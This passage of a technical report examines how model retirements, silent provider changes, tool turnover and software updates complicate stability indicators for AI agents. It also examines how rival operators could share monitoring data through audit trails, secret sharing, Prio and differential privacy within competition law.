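Providers also retire old models. By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired five Claude models from 2025, each 12 to 14 months after the date in its name. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Customers switch at their own pace during the notice period, so the mix of versions in use can keep changing for two months. After the retirement date, requests that still name the old model fail.

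OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, although its schedule shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may shut down preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. GPT-5, o3 and four of their variants are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, which could change many agents' behaviour on the same day.

Some changes happen while a model's name stays the same. OpenAI introduced the name chat-latest in May 2026 and had pointed it to a newer model three times by early October. In September, it fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after releasing the models, and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

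OpenAI announced those changes, but providers also make unannounced changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for a one-token reply and the log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible token. They compared the averages from adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

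Monitoring revealed 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Most affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be stable. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one said it makes changes regularly. Small changes were probably missed because the detection threshold was strict.

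Tools also change, but very unevenly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the official registry of Model Context Protocol servers over 89 days. On a typical day, 1.5% of entries changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days would give 36%, but only 11.9% of entries changed in that time, because the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. Following a fixed group of tools therefore gives a better estimate of turnover than compounding a daily rate.

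Registry entries miss many changes. Kraishan (2026) notes in *Same Name, Different Server* that the registry doesn't store the definitions of a server's tools, so a developer can change what a tool does without the registry recording it. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name.

Tests of live servers show faster turnover. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 internet-facing servers were unreachable three days after an earlier check, perhaps because many run only for a single job or session. These counts probably include many tools that agents seldom use, since *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed over half of 8,401 projects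 as low-value or abandoned.

An agent's performance can also change when its tools change, even if its model stays the same. Liu and colleagues had a language model alter the tools on 123 servers, imitating the changes that developers make. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did about 14% worse at completing tasks.

The software around the model changes fastest. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives version 2.1.101 for 10 April 2026 and version 2.1.116 for 20 April. If Anthropic released every version in between, a new one appeared about every 16 hours. The table applies the turnover limit to these rates.

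| What changes | Average time between changes | Longest recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, April 2026 | 16 hours | 4 minutes |
| Any of 100 model endpoints, at the average rate of suspected changes | 4 days | 26 minutes |
| Models from Anthropic or OpenAI, September to November 2026 | 10 days | 1 hour |
| Models from Anthropic alone, February to November 2026 | 25 days | 2.6 hours |
| One model endpoint, at the average rate of suspected changes | 14 months | 1.8 days |

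Real gaps vary around these averages, and if changes come at random, only 37% of gaps are at least as long as the average. But many updates hardly affect behaviour, and a change at an endpoint that few agents use adds little variance because p stays small.

### Three faults in Anthropic's models

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Anthropic's models worse, but the models' names stayed the same. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account, and *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) is its incident record.

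| Fault | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September |
| A configuration error produced stray Thai or Chinese characters in English text and mistakes in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

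The routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server, and this kind of persistence raises autocorrelation as well as variance.

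The mixture formula shows why the fault was hard to detect early on. If affected and normal replies differed by two standard deviations on some measure, the fault would have raised that measure's variance by 3% when it affected 0.8% of requests, and by 54% when it affected 16%. An outside analyst would have seen the variance rise sharply at the end of August and might have attributed the change to the agents.

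Anthropic took 30 days to fix the routing fault. Its tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed inconsistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day.

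Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the replies they needed to reproduce a fault. Some measurements would not require anyone to read a conversation. For example, a program could count characters from unexpected alphabets in each server's output and export only the totals. Anthropic added a test for such characters to its release process and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

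Something similar happened in Claude Code in spring 2026, although the models had not changed. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions, and told the model to write less on 16 April. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the March bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

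### Recording versions and separating them

The simplest remedy is to record the version with every measurement, and OpenTelemetry's conventions already include fields for the agent's version and the model that answered. This reveals a change in behaviour only if the recorded version also changes. The name Claude Sonnet 4 stayed the same throughout the 2025 faults, and a model field would have shown nothing unusual in Claude Code in 2026. Operators should therefore also record the version of the agent software, the reasoning setting, and a hash of the system instructions and tool definitions.

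Regular test requests might reveal a change on the provider's side, which a hash can't do. The method of Chauvin and colleagues would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned these, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies, but it relies on a low temperature setting, which makes the model's choice of words less random. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures, and Anthropic removed the setting from its October 2026 interface. Outsiders may therefore depend more on providers to disclose changes.

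With reliable version records, an analyst can compute an indicator for each version separately, which removes the p(1 − p)d² term but leaves fewer readings per indicator. If the versions differ only in their averages, the analyst can instead subtract each version's average from its readings and then pool them. If one version also recovers more slowly, the pooled indicator will hide part of that difference.

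Both approaches assume that the agents on each version do comparable work throughout. Early adopters may have harder tasks, so the new version's average could shift as other operators join them. Neither approach works for a queue that all versions share, because nobody can assign its length to one version.

An analyst could also follow only agents and tools that have not changed. Bharti's figures suggest that most tools would qualify over a month, but those figures may not be typical. Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security warning, so this approach would leave out some of the tools most worth watching.

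### Restarting the window

Another remedy is to discard the data from before a change and start a new window. Change-point methods estimate when a series' average, variance or autocorrelation shifted. Boettiger and Hastings consider such after-the-fact analysis of little use for advance warning, but an analyst can use it to decide when to start the new window.

Machine-learning engineers face a similar problem, called concept drift, when the patterns a model learned stop matching new data. One common response is to use a window that grows while the data look uniform and drops its older part when its older and newer data differ. This rule could be dangerous if applied directly to a stability indicator, because a loss of stability also changes the variance, and the program might discard the healthy baseline just when the analyst needs it. Analysts should therefore use separate evidence, such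 as a version record or a test request, to decide when to restart the window.

Restarting also assumes that the change was abrupt and that the system was healthy afterwards. A migration that lasts 60 days has no obvious restart date, and if the system was already weak at the restart, that weakness becomes part of the new baseline. Restarting also leaves gaps in the indicator. A process that recovers in an hour needs nearly five days to fill one window, so with a change every ten days there would be no indicator about half the time.

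Keeping the old data creates other errors. For example, combining periods with different levels of activity inflated the branching ratio estimated for E-mini futures. Removing the rollout period and interpolating across the gap is no better, because interpolation itself raises autocorrelation.

In *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, Lehnertz (2024) warns that an indicator's normal level may drift over periods much longer than an analysis window, and suggests an alarm threshold that adapts to recent values. For agents, such a threshold would prevent some false alarms after an update, but it could also adapt to a slow loss of stability and so miss it.

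### Comparing groups at one moment

The turnover limit comes from waiting for one system to produce enough independent fluctuations. If many similar systems run side by side, an analyst can measure them all at once. Suppose a company gives each of G customers a separate copy of the same service. The variance across their queues has a relative standard error of √(2/G). By the detection rule used for windows, detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 requires

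1 > 2 · (1 + 2) · √(2/G), which gives G > 72

A snapshot of 73 copies could therefore replace a window of 117 recovery times. With only ten copies, the analyst could observe all ten over windows of about 12 recovery times. If versions changed weekly, this approach could handle recovery times of up to roughly seven hours, instead of 43 minutes.

Lehnertz points out that averaging over many cases assumes that the cases recover and fail in comparable ways. The copies must also fluctuate independently. The analyst needs to know each copy's healthy level, as in the method of Bandara and colleagues. If an update changes those levels, the analyst has to measure them again.

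Comparing groups can help identify a faulty rollout. Anthropic's routing fault affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the overall peak, but at most 0.18% on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Comparing the platforms might have exposed the fault before complaints did, if their users gave the model similar work. An operator can make such comparisons fairer by choosing at random which agents receive an update first. If variance rose only among the updated agents, that would point to the update, while a rise in both groups would suggest a wider problem, or that the updated agents were disturbing the others through a shared service.

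Measuring variance across groups fails when all the groups lose stability together. If every customer's agents depend on one model provider, a slowdown there makes all their queues grow and shrink together. The variance across queues barely changes because it measures only how much they differ from one another.

Correlation between groups could reveal this, but a single snapshot contains only one example of the shared fluctuation, so the analyst again needs a long record. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest resilience* (2023) measured the correlation between neighbouring places, and even its check with shorter windows used three years of data for each correlation value. If a shared service recovers in 200 milliseconds, less than a minute of data is enough. But when a slow disturbance affects most agents at once, none of these remedies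 avoids the turnover limit.

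## Sharing records among rivals, from the US audit trail to private computation

Comparing many groups of agents at one moment requires records from many competing operators. A log of calls shows how much business a company does, what it buys and when its systems perform poorly, so few companies would give one to a rival. US exchanges and brokers hand over records of this kind every trading day because a regulator ordered it.

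The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central record of orders in US shares and share options. After the 2010 crash showed how hard it was to combine the exchanges' separate records, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build it. According to its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC adopted the rule requiring the CAT in 2012 and approved a plan for it in 2016, and the exchanges and FINRA declared it complete in July 2024.

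The SEC's older system covers only completed trades. It omits orders that traders changed or cancelled, as well as orders still waiting to be filled, where the early signs of the 2010 flash crash appeared.

### Linking one order across several firms

Suppose a customer's order goes to broker A, which passes it to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. Each firm gives the order its own number, and the firms at both ends of a handover report it. With made-up numbers, the records might look like this:

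| Reporting firm | Event | Own number | Number on arrival | Number on departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Takes the order and passes it to B | A-17 | None | R-5 |
| Broker B | Receives it and sends it to the exchange | B-42 | R-5 | R-9 |
| Exchange | Receives it and completes the trade | X-88 | R-9 | None |

A central computer matches the two R-5s and the two R-9s, then gives all three records one common number. The plan calls this a daisy chain. An agent's operator can break a trace by dropping a header, but a firm can't break the daisy chain that way because no identifier has to travel its whole length. But the computer has to wait for both sides to report, and one wrong number leaves a gap. Some trading firms want to report only one side of each handover, which would save money but remove a check on errors.

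Operators could link agents' calls the same way. If the travel agent and the hotel company's agent both logged the number of the request one sent the other, an analyst could join their records even after the hotel company restarted the trace.

As with traces, the links put events in order only within a chain, so regulators also depend on clocks. FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* requires brokers' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of official US atomic time, or within a second for clocks that record only manual events. FINRA's *6860. Time Stamps* requires timestamps in milliseconds, or in finer units if a broker's systems use them. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* gives the limit for exchanges as 100 microseconds and reports doubts that the brokers' looser limit would allow accurate data.

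The doubters had a point, because two brokers can both obey the rule while their clocks differ by 100 milliseconds. CAT recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 2.6 million every 100 milliseconds if they all fell within regular trading hours. A 100-millisecond difference would be half the recovery time of the 200-millisecond service, but it would hardly matter for agents that take minutes to finish a task.

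### Too late for a live warning

CAT runs on this timetable, counted in days after the trade:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 8 a.m. | Firms send their records |
| Day 1, noon | Firms learn of errors |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can read the raw, unlinked records |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms send corrections |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can read the corrected, linked records |

That is much faster than the three months it took to assemble the share records in 2010, but still too slow to warn of a crash that lasts minutes. CAT also wouldn't record the start of a similar crash, because it doesn't cover futures such as the E-mini.

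Until recently, regulators also received provisional links by 9 p.m. on the day after trading. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued in March, ended this as a routine. Authorized staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA can still request the links for particular days, generally for delivery by 9 p.m. on the second day or within 14 hours of a later request. (The exchanges had proposed that only senior SEC officials could ask.)

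The change should save $2 million to $3 million a year if regulators seldom need the links early. Each special run costs an estimated $8,000 to $12,000, so requesting one for each of the year's 252 trading days would cancel the saving.

The same order shortened the time that CAT keeps its records to three years, as Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports. The plan originally required six years, and the SEC had already allowed deletion after five. Three years is ample for most investigations, but anyone testing an indicator against rare collapses would want the older records.

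### What the system costs and who pays

In 2016, the SEC expected CAT to cost $55.8 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget exceeded $248 million, and after several rounds of savings the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Trading volume explains much of the excess. The plan's estimate was 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of the number of events in 2024.

Cloud computing fees were $135 million that year, or about 88 cents per million events. At that price, recording the 80 spans a second that a thousand coding agents might produce would cost about $6 a day. Recording the calls of a service that handles 10,000 a second would cost roughly $277,000 a year. A smaller recording system would cost more per event because its fixed costs would be spread over fewer events. Even so, cost is probably not the main obstacle to a central record of agents' activity.

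Privacy has been a more persistent problem. The original plan required customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC waived the social security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020. It later exempted names, addresses and years of birth as well, because thieves could use such data to impersonate customers (Markets Media, *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT*, 2025). In January 2026, the SEC made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the deletion of data that CAT already held.

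CAT records a coded number for each customer, which lets regulators follow that customer's trades across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. An indicator for agents would need no more than such a code, since it only has to show that two calls came from the same operator, not who the operator is. Not everyone is satisfied with the code, and the SEC has asked the public whether trading records still raise privacy concerns without names attached.

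The industry has also fought over who pays for the audit trail. In July 2025, an appeals court threw out the SEC's formula for dividing the costs between exchanges and brokers. The SEC approved a revised formula on 16 March 2026, and opponents challenged it in court eight days later. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the brokers' trade group, blames insular decisions and cost overruns on the way exchanges run the system.

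On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking control of the data in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Randall, 2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC, and that Congress would fund the system. The American Securities Association, which has long objected to CAT as a "honeypot" of investors' data, welcomed the plan. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that FINRA, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel were among those who had supported funding from Congress, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. The proposal reopens the question of who should own CAT, which took 12 years to build and was completed two years ago.

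### Adding numbers without revealing them

Many indicators need only a total, which rivals can compute without showing anyone their own figures. The simplest method is additive secret sharing. Suppose three operators want to know how many tasks are waiting across all their agents, which nobody can observe directly. Operator A has 120 tasks waiting, B has 300 and C has 80.

Each operator splits its count into three numbers. It picks two at random between 0 and 999 and chooses the third so that the last three digits of their sum equal its count. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two operators.

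| Operator's count | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 120 | 417 | 866 | 837 |
| B: 300 | 952 | 75 | 273 |
| C: 80 | 608 | 341 | 131 |
| Column sum, last three digits | 977 | 282 | 241 |

A's three shares add up to 2,120, which ends in 120. Each operator then adds up its column and publishes the last three digits. The published numbers add up to 1,500, whose last three digits give the true total, 500. (Real systems use a much larger range than 1,000, so that no total can exceed it.)

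B has seen 866 from A and 341 from C, and these shares would have been equally likely whatever the counts were. From the total and its own count, B can work out that A and C have 200 tasks between them, but not how many each has. If B and C pool their counts, they can subtract them from the total to find A's. No cryptography can prevent this, because the calculation uses only the published total and their own counts. The remedy is to have more participants.

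Repeating the procedure every 100 milliseconds produces a series of totals, from which anyone can calculate the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation in the usual way. The totals also contain information that none of the operators has alone:

Var(A + B + C) = Var(A) + Var(B) + Var(C) + 2 · [Cov(A, B) + Cov(A, C) + Cov(B, C)]

If each operator's count has a variance of 100 and the three fluctuate independently, the total has a variance of 300. If they begin to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, every covariance is 50 and the total's variance doubles to 600. Each operator's own variance would still be 100, so no operator would notice anything unusual in its own records.

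The arithmetic takes almost no time, so the delay comes from two rounds of messages, one for the shares and one for the column sums. If a message takes 40 milliseconds, each total arrives about 80 milliseconds late, which is soon enough for the 200-millisecond service. The operators also need to read their counts at the same moment, so clock errors matter here as much as they do in CAT.

A missing participant is a more serious problem. If C's systems fail before it publishes its column sum, the other two sums are useless, and the monitor stops working just when the operators need it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme in which any agreed number of participants, say three out of five, can recover the result. But any three could also collude to recover an individual count.

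### From bank exposures to millions of phones

Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed this kind of computation for finance in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012). Banks guard their positions as trade secrets, but a regulator needs to know whether many of them hold the same ones. The paper gives protocols for computing sums, variances, correlations and measures of concentration without a trusted third party. In an example using the real-estate loans of three large US banks, the protocols compute the exact total from disguised figures that look like random noise.

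The protocols assume that banks enter their true figures. A bank close to failure has a strong reason to enter false ones, which are harder to detect because the inputs are secret. An operator whose agents are causing trouble would have the same reason to misreport.

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, deals with part of this problem. Participants send their shares to a few servers with different owners instead of to one another. They attach a short proof that the hidden value is within a permitted range, such as 0 to 1,000. The servers can check the proof without learning the value, so nobody can distort the total by reporting a billion waiting tasks. However, a participant can still report a false value within the range, such as 200 when the true number is 900.

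Prio keeps each value private as long as one server is honest, because a single missing share hides the value, but any dishonest server can corrupt the total. It therefore matters a great deal who runs the servers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to collect statistics from their exposure-notification software in several US states. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, ran one server and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other. Millions of phones could take part if their owners agreed, so scale is unlikely to be an obstacle for agents.

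Prio can also compute a variance across participants, which suits the snapshot method of Bandara and colleagues. Each operator would submit the difference d between its current queue and its healthy level, along with d² and a proof that the second number is the square of the first. The servers would publish only the two sums, and

variance across operators = average of d² − (average of d)²

Nobody would learn which operator's queue had grown.

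### The price of added noise

Exact totals can expose a participant. If one operator joins on Tuesday and the total rises by 300, everyone can guess its count. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to published results. The noise must be large enough that any result would be almost as likely with or without a particular operator's data. The parameter ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and a smaller ε means more noise.

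Like measurement error, this noise distorts both indicators. If V is the true variance, ρ the true autocorrelation and v the variance of independent noise added to each reading, then

measured variance = V + v

measured autocorrelation = ρ · V/(V + v)

The table applies this to a system that recovers in 200 milliseconds, with a reading every 100 milliseconds and normally distributed noise. The arrows show the change when the recovery rate halves. The last column gives the window needed to detect that change from the variance, calculated with Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's rule.

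| Noise variance v (healthy V = 1) | Measured variance | Measured autocorrelation | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 → 2 | 0.61 → 0.78 | 24 s |
| 1 | 2 → 3 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 38 s |
| 4 | 5 → 6 | 0.12 → 0.26 | 1 min 56 s |
| 9 | 10 → 11 | 0.06 → 0.14 | 6 min 13 s |

An analyst who knows v can subtract it from the measured variance. This removes the bias but not the extra scatter, so the windows must still be as long as those in the table.

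Frequent publication makes this much worse. Anyone can average out the noise over many readings, so protecting an operator over a whole day takes more noise per reading than protecting it in a single reading. With normally distributed noise, the standard deviation has to grow with the square root of the number of releases. A reading every 100 milliseconds means 864,000 releases a day and a standard deviation about 930 times as large as for a single release. It would be better to compute the variance inside the private system and publish one noisy value every 24 seconds, which means 3,600 releases a day and reduces the factor to 60.

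The noise must also be large enough to hide the biggest participant. Among 10,000 small operators, the noise needed to hide any one of them barely changes the total. If one company runs a third of all the agents, the noise needed to hide it will obscure the data from all the others. Differential privacy is therefore probably not useful in a market with a few dominant operators, although secret sharing is.

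### What a total conceals

Suppose a disturbance adds eight tasks, and each round of activity triggers half as many new tasks as the round before. The added tasks could pass back and forth between two operators, or one operator's agents could keep triggering more tasks for themselves.

| Round | Back and forth: A | Back and forth: B | A alone: A | A alone: B | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
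| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The totals are identical in both cases, so they give the same recovery rate and the same warning. But blocking calls between A and B would stop the disturbance in one case and have no effect in the other.

Totals also hide changes that cancel out. If half of A's work shifts to B, the total stays the same even though B may be close to its limit. Totals will also hide one small operator losing stability among large, stable ones, as in the masking formula.

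Private computation is better at detecting a problem than at locating it. To help locate one, the participants could agree to compute more, such as how closely operator B's activity follows operator A's a moment later. But with 100 operators, there are 9,900 such relationships to estimate. Estimating a weak one takes far more data than estimating a variance, and publishing a strong one reveals who depends on whom, which operators often want to keep secret.

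### What competition law lets rivals exchange

Rivals that share data also risk breaking competition law. In the United States, an agreement to fix prices is illegal whatever its effects, while courts usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effects. Sharing current prices, future plans or output figures is risky because it helps companies coordinate. Sharing old figures that combine many companies is much safer.

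For years, lawyers relied on a rule of thumb from a 1996 statement on health care by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. They treated an exchange of data as safe if a third party ran it, the data were at least three months old, and each statistic combined at least five companies, none of which contributed more than a quarter. A live total from operators A, B and C would have failed because the data were too recent, there were only three companies, and at least one of them would have contributed more than a quarter.

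The agencies withdrew that statement in 2023, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. One of their concerns was that modern software can extract a great deal from old or combined data. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents. The settlement would let RealPage train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old.

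The two agencies have treated security information more favourably. In April 2014, they said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat data was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Such data are usually technical, like the signature of a malicious program, and rivals learn little from them about each other's prices or plans.

By the same reasoning, some agent observables should be easier to share than others. A queue's recovery time reveals almost nothing about a company's business, while message volume roughly measures output and spending reveals costs. An operator could reduce the legal risk by exporting a recovery time, or a variance divided by its healthy value, instead of raw counts. However, this is an inference from the agencies' reasoning about security, and no regulator appears to have approved sharing live stability data.

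Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share threat indicators under its rules, exempts those exchanges from competition law, and requires companies to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act concerns unauthorized attempts to harm a system, so it would probably cover a worm that spreads among AI assistants but not a retry storm among well-behaved agents.

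The Act's protection has also become unreliable, which makes it hard for a company to build a permanent data exchange on it. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it that November and extended it again in early 2026, but only until 30 September 2026.

### Voluntary bodies and incident reports

The main sharing arrangement among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That could help members respond to an attack that works on several companies' models. But the agreement does not provide a feed of measurements, and most companies that run agents, or the services agents call, are not part of it.

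Banks, power companies and other industries have had similar bodies for sharing information about cyber threats since the late 1990s. The US government's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI in July 2025. Members of such bodies usually report a threat after someone has recognized it, but an indicator of instability also requires readings from uneventful periods, which show what a healthy system looks like.

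Incident-reporting laws have the same limitation. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These laws cover model developers and focus on severe harm. A cascade among thousands of ordinary agents could shut down a service for hours without any developer having to report it.

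Under a stricter rule, telephone companies must notify the Federal Communications Commission within two hours of discovering a large enough outage, measured by its length and the number of users affected. A comparable rule for services that agents use would produce a consistent list of failures. Analysts could then check whether an indicator had risen before each failure, which nobody outside the company concerned can do now.

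### Speed, detail, coverage and trust

The three approaches have almost opposite strengths:

| | Compulsory collection (CAT) | Voluntary exchange | Private computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two days for raw records, six for linked ones | Hours to weeks | Under a second for simple totals |
| Detail | Every order, linked across firms | Whatever members choose to report | Only the statistics agreed in advance |
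| Coverage | All firms under the regulator's authority | Members | Participants |
| Trust required | The central operator and everyone with access | The other members | Servers that do not collude, and honest figures |

CAT's slowness is partly a choice. Most of the six days are spent correcting and linking records, which a simple count doesn't need. A regulator could collect counts every second and leave the detailed records for later, but it would still have to persuade companies to trust it with live data.

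A regulator could also require operators to join a private computation, which would provide the coverage of a compulsory system without a central store for thieves to attack. False figures would remain the weak point. To deter them, each operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its detailed counts every day, so that any later change could be detected. Inspectors could then visit a few operators at random and check the fingerprints against the original logs. If they visited one operator in twenty each month, an operator that lied all year would have a 46% chance of being inspected.
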